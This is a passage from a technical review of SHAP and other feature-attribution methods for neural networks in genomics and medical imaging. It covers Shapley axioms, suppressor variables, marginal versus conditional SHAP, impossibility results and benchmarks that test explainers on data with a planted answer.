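Several genes can also share a pixel from the start, as in DeepInsight, where the network receives only their average. One option is to report every gene in a high-scoring pixel, but this can put genes on the list just because of where they sit. Another is to treat the averaging as an extra first layer of the model, as G-DeepSHAP's method for chains of models allows. Because an average is a linear function, this method divides the pixel's score in proportion to each gene's difference from the baseline. If a pixel scores 0.6 and its two genes are 3 units and 1 unit above the baseline, they get 0.45 and 0.15. The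 split depends only on how much each gene moved the average, so the first gene's larger score is not evidence that the network has learned anything about that gene in particular. If one gene rises as much as the other falls, the average stays the same and both get zero.

*Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* (Ersavas, Smith and Mattick, 2024) introduced DeepMapper, which avoids the problem by giving every gene its own pixel. It folds the list of genes into a square, in its existing order or one the user supplies, without grouping similar genes. It trains a network several times on different splits of the data, computes attributions with any method the user chooses, and averages them for each class.

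The researchers compared DeepMapper with DeepInsight on 6,216 tumour samples, using 19,319 genes. DeepMapper placed the genes on a 139 by 139 grid, leaving two pixels empty, while DeepInsight used a 224 by 224 grid. Accuracy on new samples was 97.5% for DeepMapper and 97.6% for DeepInsight. DeepMapper converted the data in a third of a second, compared with a minute and a half for DeepInsight, and trained in 9 minutes instead of 24. Some of the difference in training time must come from image size, since DeepInsight's images have about 2.6 times as many pixels.

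Ersavas and colleagues also trained a network on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in the same way for every image. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. If scrambling does so little harm even with real pictures, a gene grid doesn't need meaningful neighbours, and giving each gene its own pixel makes the results easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy.

Gene scores can also be combined into scores for pathways, the sets of genes that take part in a common process. A plain sum counts a gene twice if it belongs to two sets. The group rescale rule by Chen and colleagues puts all genes without a set into a residual group, then scales the group totals so that they again add up to the change in the prediction. If two overlapping sets have totals of 2 each, the residual group has 1 and the change is 3, the scaled scores are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6. Adding another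 overlapping set would change these scores even if the network and the gene scores stayed the same.

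## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among features that satisfies four mathematical rules, called axioms. The axioms determine how to divide the prediction once the analyst has decided what the model outputs when features are absent, but not whether a high-scoring feature is related to the biology. Theorists have found cases in which even exact SHAP values give credit to features unrelated to the label, and have proved that some common interpretations of the scores are unreliable for neural networks.

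### The four axioms

The axioms apply to any game in which a group of players $S$ earns $v(S)$:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what they all earn together, minus what the empty group earns.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group have the same value.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any group has a value of zero.
- Additivity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

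Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all four axioms, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) recounts. The earlier example, $f = 2a + bc$ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, shows why. Additivity lets us split it into the games $2a$ and $bc$. In the game $2a$, $b$ and $c$ are null players, so $a$ gets the whole 2 by efficiency. In $bc$, $a$ is a null player, and $b$ and $c$ are symmetric, so they get 0.5 each. The same steps work for any model, because every game is a sum of simple games in which the players earn a fixed amount only if every member of a particular set is present.

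Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three properties, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. They are local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets no credit), and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, that feature's score does not fall).

These rules hold for the game $v$, which combines the network with the background data, but not always for the network alone. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each input is either 1 or 2. Suppose $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of the background samples and $x_2$ is 2 in half of them. When both inputs are 2, $x_1$ scores 0.1 and $x_2$ scores 0.5, although swapping them would not change the output. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, since a value far from its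 average does more to explain an unusual prediction. For the same reason, a gene with high expression in nearly every sample will score low, however strongly the network depends on it.

Under the null-player axiom, a feature that never changes $v$ must score zero, but a feature that scores zero may still change the output, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) regard axioms of this type as sensible checks that do not define a correct explanation.

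### Suppressor features

Suppose a network predicts disease severity from measurements of two genes, A and B. A is the sum of a disease signal and batch noise, a technical error shared by samples processed together, and B contains only that same noise. The best model is A − B, which cancels the noise and recovers the signal exactly.

In a sample with a signal of 1 and noise of 2, A is 3, B is 2 and the model outputs 1. With baselines of zero, adding A raises the output by 3 and adding B lowers it by 2, whichever is added first. The SHAP values are therefore 3 for A and −2 for B, which correctly sum to 1, but B is unrelated to the disease. A biologist who saw the −2 might conclude that activity of gene B protects against the disease.

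B is a suppressor feature, one that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. A better approximation would not change the scores, because KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients all give the exact Shapley values for a linear model like this one. B's score also stays high when averaged over samples. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the average absolute score is 1.78 for A and 1.60 for B, so B ranks close behind A.

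The score of −2 correctly describes the effect of changing B while leaving A alone. But a real change in batch noise would alter both, and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues use an example like this to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case. Their first feature is a label of −1 or 1 plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. Their second is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have a correlation of $c$. For the best possible linear classifier, the usual SHAP values are

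$$\phi_1 = \alpha x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The second feature, the suppressor, gets zero credit only if $c$ or $x_2$ is zero. With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. In some other cases the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large in magnitude as the informative feature's, so keeping only the highest-scoring features does not protect against selecting suppressors.

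Wilming and colleagues derived similar results for integrated gradients and LIME. They also found that pixel flipping, a common way to test attributions by removing features and measuring the loss of accuracy, assigns importance to the suppressor. An attribution that highlights a suppressor can therefore pass that test. A few methods assigned the suppressor exactly zero importance, including a version of Shapley values that divides up the share of variation explained by a single fitted model. Refitting the model for each subset of features makes that version assign the suppressor nonzero importance.

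These formulas cover a linear model with two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from Stefan Haufe's group, cautions that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields. Expression data are likely to contain suppressors, since a batch effect can shift many genes at once.

Nonlinear models have the same problem. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) constructed a label that is positive when two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. KernelSHAP assigned substantial importance to $x_3$, which contains only noise.

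Their remedy, PatternLocal, takes the simple linear model that a method such as KernelSHAP fits around one prediction. It then measures how strongly each input varies with that model's output in similar training samples. In the two-gene example, the output, A − B, is the signal. Only A varies with the signal, so B gets zero. However, PatternLocal would also credit a third gene that always followed the signal, even if the network ignored that gene. It also requires a feature to mean the same thing in different samples, so it suits a gene grid better than a microscope slide.

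Researchers in Haufe's group want attribution methods to credit a feature only if it is associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. As a definition of importance, this is too narrow for genes that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all people, independently of the other. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, even though together they determine it.

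*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) therefore keeps the combinations but changes how it treats the other features. In its main example, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 129 is expected in a healthy patient who ate 110 grams, but after only 10 grams it suggests diabetes. Shapley values that treat the glucose level as an observation therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, although eating one does not treat the disease. cc-Shapley ("causal context") instead treats the other features as if an experimenter had set their values. A glucose level set by an experimenter carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero.

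Martin and Haufe also predicted the level of a signalling protein, PKA, from other proteins in the same network. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values showed the relationship as mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley showed it as slightly positive. cc-Shapley needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and nobody has a reliable one for thousands of genes. It also needs two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. Martin and Haufe note that it does not suit images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. It also explains the label and not an existing model, so it measures how a feature is associated with the label, not whether a model uses that feature.

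### Correlated features

Suppose two genes always have identical expression, 0 in half of all samples and 1 in the other half, and a network outputs the expression of gene 1. The average output is 0.5. In a sample where both genes have expression 1, the output is 1, so SHAP has a difference of 0.5 to divide between the genes.

Marginal SHAP draws the replacement for an absent gene from the background data, ignoring the genes that remain. Conditional SHAP draws it only from samples that match on the remaining genes. The choice between them matters when gene 2 is present and gene 1 is absent.

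| Genes present | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP values of genes 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal values identify the gene that the network uses. The conditional values show that both genes carry the same information, but not which one the network uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and approximated them with marginal ones. The most common SHAP software computes marginal values, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*.

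Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right choice, because the inputs to a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the genes in a cell. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it and leave the others unchanged, as in an experiment, and this gives the marginal version. Conditional SHAP can give credit to an input that the program ignores, as it does with gene 2. It therefore breaks the null-player axiom if we state the axiom for the model's own predictions, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does.

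*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP runs the network on a sample with gene 1 active and gene 2 silent, a combination that never occurs, so training doesn't constrain the network's output there. For example, a second network that computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the same output as the first on every real sample, because the two genes are always equal. Its marginal SHAP values are 5.5 and −5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the first network. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both networks.

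Frye and colleagues showed that marginal SHAP values can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values changed little. Similarly, a diagnostic network could ignore an input that records the hospital and get the same information from inputs correlated with it.

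They also tested marginal and conditional SHAP on artificial outliers. Each sample had 20 noisy readings of one hidden state, and in the outliers the first five readings showed the opposite state. A detector found every outlier. A correct explanation would give those five readings the largest scores, but marginal SHAP failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. The test somewhat favours conditional SHAP, because a broken correlation between readings made these samples outliers.

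Frye and colleagues proved that, for a network that predicts as well as the data allow, conditional SHAP measures how well the features predict the label. It can still give nonzero scores to suppressors, which help prediction in combination with other features. In the example of genes A and B, with the same normal distributions, the conditional scores are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the suppressor. B's marginal score was −2, so its sign has changed.

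*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced a third option, which uses known causal relations between the features. Suppose genes 1 and 2 match because gene 1 switches on gene 2. Setting gene 1 then changes gene 2, but setting gene 2 doesn't change gene 1.

| Scores of genes 1 and 2 | Network uses gene 1 | Network uses gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
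| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Causal Shapley values give credit to a gene that acts on the prediction through another gene, but Martin and Haufe found that they still assign a large breakfast a negative contribution to a diabetes prediction. Many papers confusingly call marginal Shapley values "interventional", even though these ignore causal relations between the features.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends marginal SHAP for finding faults in a model and conditional SHAP for measuring how well features predict in the observed data. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), both have practical drawbacks, since marginal SHAP requires predictions for unrealistic inputs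 and conditional SHAP requires a second model of how the features depend on each other. With thousands of genes and a few hundred samples, that second model may be harder to get right than the network itself.

No version of SHAP can make one network represent all the networks that would predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can match the trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. If one training run produces a model that relies more on gene 1 and another produces one that relies more on gene 2, a ranking must reverse to match both models, and one that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or tie the genes. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. For a biologist,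 a tie between two interchangeable genes is more useful than an order that depends on the random seed.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that credit is not unique when inputs depend on each other, and that ignoring the dependence produces unrealistic inputs. So instead of using attributions, they studied the internal features of a network trained on more than 100,000 images of neurons from healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. This avoids dividing credit among pixels, but someone still has to show that the internal features correspond to real biology.

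### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that if an attribution method is both complete and linear, it is unsafe to infer from a gene's positive score that a little more of the gene would raise the prediction. A method is complete if its scores have the correct sum, as the efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

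The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some background data lie outside the small range that the analyst is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

A model with one gene shows how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0, the gene's expression is 1, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual expression. Every complete method must give the gene a score of 1. But the output could still be rising at an expression of 1, it could have peaked at 1.5 at an expression of 0.8 and be falling, or it could have reached 1 at an expression of 0.5 and stayed flat. A slight increase in expression would raise the prediction in the first case, lower it in the second and leave it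 unchanged in the third, but the score is the same in all three. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that behaves that way and whose input receives that score.

The theorem concerns a test that uses the SHAP score to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. The test's sensitivity and specificity (its success rates for each behaviour) cannot add up to more than 1, which is what guessing achieves. These are worst-case rates over all the models the assumptions allow, so the theorem does not imply that SHAP is wrong about half of the networks people train. For linear models, SHAP gives the right direction once the analyst accounts for whether the feature is above or below its baseline.

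Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these effects at close to chance level in almost all tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was a severe one for SHAP because it changed single pixels, while the software had computed the scores by hiding groups of pixels.

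The theorem still allows several approaches. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the analyst can run the network on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random changes to one feature are enough to detect an output change of 0.01 about 92% of the time, if the feature moves by up to 0.05 and the output never changes faster than the feature. For ten features that may act together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A biologist with a short list of genes can therefore check the network's response to each gene with few runs, but cannot check every combination.

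The proof does not directly cover one-hot DNA because, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, it extends to discrete features only if they take more than a few values. The effects of single-base changes in DNA are also simple to check directly. Each base has three alternatives, so testing every single-base change in a 1,000-base sequence takes 3,000 model runs.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

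In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that exact Shapley values can rank features that play no part in a prediction above the ones that determine it.

The argument depends on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if keeping those features at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

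Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1), $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.25, to 1. Adding $x_2$ first raises it to 1.25, and adding $x_1$ then lowers it by 0.25. The two contributions of $x_1$ cancel, so its SHAP value is 0, while $x_2$ gets 0.25.

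The arithmetic is correct, and the example shows that a score of zero is not evidence that a network does not use a gene. Whether it shows that SHAP is wrong depends on the question being asked. SHAP explains why the output is 1 instead of the average of 0.75, and that average includes cases with $x_1 = 0$, where $x_2$ has a large effect. The scores also depend on the background. With the single baseline (0,1), $x_1$ gets −0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0, which agrees with the logical definition. With the baseline (0,0), $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 1.

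*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute SHAP score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common they are. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the examples to models with numerical outputs, including some whose output cannot change abruptly.

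Huang and Marques-Silva discuss possible objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One is that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and they reply that they used a well-established one. Another is that counterexamples should come from practical classifiers. This objection has some force, because proving that failures exist does not show how often they occur in trained image networks. They also note that using the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction, instead of sets from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, would not fix the problem with the scores.

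The logical definition also has a weakness in biology, because a guarantee must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no cell could have. In a network that takes thousands of genes as input, extreme values of the genes not held fixed could probably change almost any prediction. A set of genes would then have to be very large to guarantee the prediction, and most genes would count as relevant.

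*The Explanation Game* (2025) advises against using existing SHAP scores where explanations must be rigorous. It proposes keeping Shapley's formula but changing the game to which it is applied. In the simplest such game, a group of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ then gets a Shapley value of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, an alternative to the Shapley value that gives every group the same weight.

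The main obstacle is computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that counting the minimal guaranteeing sets of each size is intractable for almost every interesting type of classifier. Létoffé and colleagues describe more efficient algorithms for computing corrected scores, but a convolutional network with 19,044 inputs is far larger than the small tables and trees on which the dispute began.

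## Tests on data with a planted answer

Theory shows that SHAP can credit irrelevant features, but not how often this happens in trained image networks. To measure that, researchers build datasets in which they choose the features that determine the label. They train a network until it predicts well on new samples, compute attributions, and check how much of the credit falls on the planted features.

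In an image, the planted features are a set of pixels, $F$. One simple score is the precision among the top pixels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\text{Top}_n \cap F|}{|F|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels in $F$, and $\text{Top}_n$ contains the $n$ pixels with the largest absolute attributions. If a planted shape covers 400 pixels, and 300 of the 400 pixels in $\text{Top}_n$ lie inside it, the precision is 0.75. Choosing 400 pixels at random from a 270 by 270 image would give a precision of about 0.005 on average.

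Because beating chance is easy, some studies also compare explainers with edge filters, which mark abrupt changes in brightness without using the network. If an edge filter finds the planted shape as well as SHAP does, SHAP's success is not evidence that its map reflects the network.

Two other scores appear below. The first is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on planted pixels. The second is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the attribution would have to move to match the planted pixels, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image. A map that misses a small lesion by one pixel gets a share of zero but a very small earth mover's distance.

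### Shapes in noise

XAI-TRIS, a benchmark from Stefan Haufe's group, hides shapes from the game Tetris in noisy images. Gjølbye and colleagues used it to test PatternLocal, their correction for suppressors, against older methods. They generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each a weighted sum of blurred shapes and random noise, for each of several tasks:

- Linear: a T near the top left marks one class, and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
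- XOR ("exclusive or"): both shapes appear, each either positive (added to the image) or negative (subtracted from it). They have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other.
- Rigid: the shapes appear at random positions, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees.

In the linear task, the planted answer includes both locations, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. In the XOR task, neither shape predicts the class by itself, so a network has to combine them.

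Each task has two kinds of background. One has independent noise in each pixel. For the other, the researchers smooth the noise, so pixels outside a shape carry information about the noise inside it and can act as suppressors.

Gjølbye and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks to at least 90% accuracy. They tested explainers including DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientShap, a Captum method related to GradientExplainer. They did not report KernelSHAP separately because they regard it as a special case of LIME. Where a method had adjustable settings, they ran 200 trials to find the settings that best matched the planted answer on a separate set of images. A biologist with real data has no planted answer to tune against, so these scores are probably better than the same methods would achieve in practice.

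PatternLocal did best on the XOR task and on rigid shapes in independent noise. For rigid shapes in correlated noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers, including GradientShap, but two edge filters that ignore the network, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat PatternLocal. The filters therefore located the shapes better than a SHAP method did. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines, which make them easy for a filter to find.

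They also varied the background in XOR images of 8 by 8 pixels, keeping the signal strength fixed while gradually replacing independent noise with correlated noise. The maps from every method except PatternLocal got worse. This supports the theoretical prediction that attribution methods wrongly credit suppressors, although a correlated background may also change what the network learns.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

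Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, used a more realistic background: MRI slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. They made lesions by blurring random noise, converting it to black and white, and wearing away the edges of the white blobs. They then sorted the blobs by compactness,

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

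where $A$ is a blob's area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a strip eight times as long as it is wide 0.31. Blobs above 0.8 became "regular" lesions and blobs below 0.4 "irregular" ones. Each slice received three to five lesions of one type, and the network had to classify the type. The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, which are markers of ageing and of some diseases of the brain.

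The researchers used VGG-16, a convolutional network designed for photographs. They started from versions trained either on ordinary photographs or on MRI slices labelled by sex, and retrained varying numbers of layers on the lesion task. All but the least retrained networks exceeded 90% accuracy. They then applied seven explainers, including GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, and compared them with edge filters and with maps from an untrained network.

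GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT both used an all-black baseline, so black pixels, including those in the empty space around the head, received zero attribution regardless of what the network had learned.

On 2,371 slices that every trained network classified correctly, most maps highlighted some lesions but usually missed others. Precision varied from very good to very poor across slices, even for accurate networks. An explainer's good average precision is therefore weak evidence that its map of one patient's scan is correct.

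The networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate overall. But when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI slices had better maps with every explainer, so the most accurate network may not have the best maps.

Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the test on smaller slices (128 by 128 pixels) with a simpler convolutional network. They scored the maps twice, once with all attributions and once with only those above 90% of the map's maximum.

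| Method | Share on lesions, all | Distance, all | Share on lesions, strongest | Distance, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientShap | 10% | 0.102 | 45% | 0.158 |
| DeepLIFT | 10% | 0.103 | 43% | 0.171 |
| Laplace filter | 4% | 0.131 | 0% | 0.185 |
| Sobel filter | 5% | 0.137 | 0% | 0.276 |
| LIME | 3% | 0.171 | 2% | 0.196 |
| PatternLocal | 3% | 0.166 | 17% | 0.102 |

GradientShap put about twice as much of its credit on lesions as the edge filters did, so here its maps added some information beyond the outlines in the picture. But 90% of its credit fell outside the lesions, and the distance of 0.102 is about 18 pixels. A much larger share of its strongest scores, 45% on average, fell on lesions. The standard deviation was 42 percentage points, so in many slices these scores must have fallen almost entirely on lesions or almost entirely outside them.

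PatternLocal's advantage depends on which attributions are scored. It ranked near the bottom when all attributions counted, but had the best distance score when only the strongest counted. Even then, GradientShap placed a larger share of its strongest attributions on lesions. PatternLocal and LIME also worked on superpixels, which cannot follow the border of a small lesion exactly. KernelSHAP has the same limitation when it scores superpixels.

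### Motifs in simulated DNA

For DNA, researchers can insert known motifs into artificial sequences. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted the motifs of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, separately, together or not at all. They then compared each explainer's scores with how strongly the sequence matched the motif. DeepLIFT gave the results they wanted when it used the RevealCancel rule. Newer software such as *inMOTIFin* (2025) can simulate regulatory sequences for such tests.

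*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) reused the design to check how closely fast methods approximate Shapley values. The network had two convolutional layers and was built to detect short patterns such as GATAA in sequences of 200 bases. Exact values could not feasibly be computed, so the researchers ran about 800,000 rounds of random sampling on each of 50 sequences until the estimates stabilized. Among methods that pass scores back through the network, DeepLIFT came closest to these estimates when it used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected one. Only sampling and DASP, the paper's own method, did better.

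That result suggests that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values well on a small network, but it does not test whether DeepLIFT attributed the predictions to the motifs. If the exact Shapley values were highest for the wrong bases, a perfect approximation would be too.

*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFTShap (another implementation of DeepSHAP) and in silico mutagenesis on one convolutional network trained on TAL and GATA binding. In silico mutagenesis changes one base at a time and records the effect on the output. On the same five sequences, the three methods disagreed heavily and sometimes gave the true motifs opposite signs.

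All three methods explained the same network, so the disagreement can't come from differences in what a network had learned. Some disagreement is normal, because mutagenesis measures the effect of single changes while the other two methods compare the whole sequence with a baseline. Five sequences are too few to estimate how often the methods disagree on sign. Even so, a negative DeepSHAP score is not enough to conclude that a motif reduces binding in the model.

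### Explanation Verification

A biologist can also test an explainer on data with a planted answer before interpreting real results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) call this Explanation Verification in *Best Practices for Interpretable Machine Learning in Computational Biology*. The biologist keeps the network design and explainer from the real study, but trains the network and tests the explainer on synthetic data with a known rule. The researchers tried this on three published applications. They did not use SHAP itself, but they did use DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on.

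The first application was BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind DNA, base by base. DeepLIFT scored the planted motifs significantly above the background 54% of the time when one motif determined binding or two motifs competed (averaged over five motifs), but only 1.5% of the time when two motifs cooperated (averaged over 20 pairs).

Two motifs that work only as a pair should share the credit equally, like $b$ and $c$ in the earlier example, so Shapley values do not predict such a collapse. Either DeepLIFT's rules failed to pass the credit back to the motifs, or the network had not learned the combination well enough. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right.

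For microscopy, the researchers added an artificial circular feature to the images used by a network that classifies cells by their stage in the cell cycle. They explained the network's predictions with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's internal values. The average intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted and planted regions divided by the total area they cover, was 0.192. If the two regions were equally large, about a third of each would overlap the other. Grad-CAM usually highlighted the right part of the image but distorted the shape and favoured its corners, so it could direct a biologist to a structure without reliably showing its outline.

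Their third test used simulated gene expression and a network whose internal nodes stand for known regulatory proteins. The network's weights served as the explanation. Some importance went to proteins outside the planted pathway, and only 18% of the weights had the intended sign, compared with about half expected by chance. One likely reason for the wrong signs is that two negative weights in a row have the same overall effect as two positive ones. The most important connections stayed the same across training runs, so consistency did not guarantee correctness in this test.

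### When a network takes another route

Tests on trained networks compare the attribution with the rule the designer built into the data, but the network may have learned a different rule. According to a guide to evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, the central assumption is that accurate predictions imply the intended reasoning. If that is false, a mismatch may come from the network rather than the attribution method.

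For example, all the lesions in a slice of the lesion benchmark are of one type, so a network could classify the slice from a single lesion. If it used one of four equally large lesions, a perfectly faithful map would have a precision of only about 0.25. The share of credit on planted pixels avoids this problem, because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving some of them out. But it still penalises a faithful map when the network uses pixels the designer did not plant, including suppressors. Whether crediting those pixels is an error depends on whether the analyst wants to find what the network uses or what is associated with the label.

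Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed such a shortcut in a toy example. They trained a network on just two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network's accuracy was 100% on the full images and on the edge objects alone, but fell to 50%, which is chance, on the central objects alone. A faithful attribution would give the central object no credit, and so would fail a test that counted both objects as correct.

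Averaging attributions over many retrained networks can help if the networks use different objects, but not if they all rely on the same shortcut.

#### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly what it computed. In their main test, an image contains several coloured patches on a uniform background, and the network picks the colour that covers the most pixels. It detects exact colour values, counts the matching pixels and converts the counts into class probabilities.

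The detectors use rectified linear units, written $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For a whole number $x$, this function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 otherwise:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

To detect the value 5, the network computes $I_{>4}(x) - I_{>5}(x)$. This is $1 - 0 = 1$ for $x = 5$, $1 - 1 = 0$ for $x = 6$, and $0 - 0 = 0$ for $x = 4$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour. The full network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about the size of a small trained network.

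Every patch pixel affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of rival colours lower it. A method passed the test if its F1 score against this known answer was at least 0.5.

| Explainer | Setting | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative credit scored separately | No |
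| Integrated gradients | Baseline is the true background colour | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Black baseline | No |
| LIME | Superpixels from SAM, a modern segmentation model | Yes |
| LIME | Superpixels from the older Felzenszwalb algorithm | No |

DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, although the network treats all pixels of one colour alike. Exact Shapley values would be equal for pixels of the same colour, by the symmetry axiom, if the baseline were the uniform background. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar mixture of signs with a trained network on photographs, where the correct scores are unknown.

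The black baseline failed even though the true background was only slightly lighter, at 20 out of 255 in each colour. Because background pixels differ from the baseline, they can receive credit. The choice of superpixels determined LIME's result, and KernelSHAP also depends on superpixels when it explains images.

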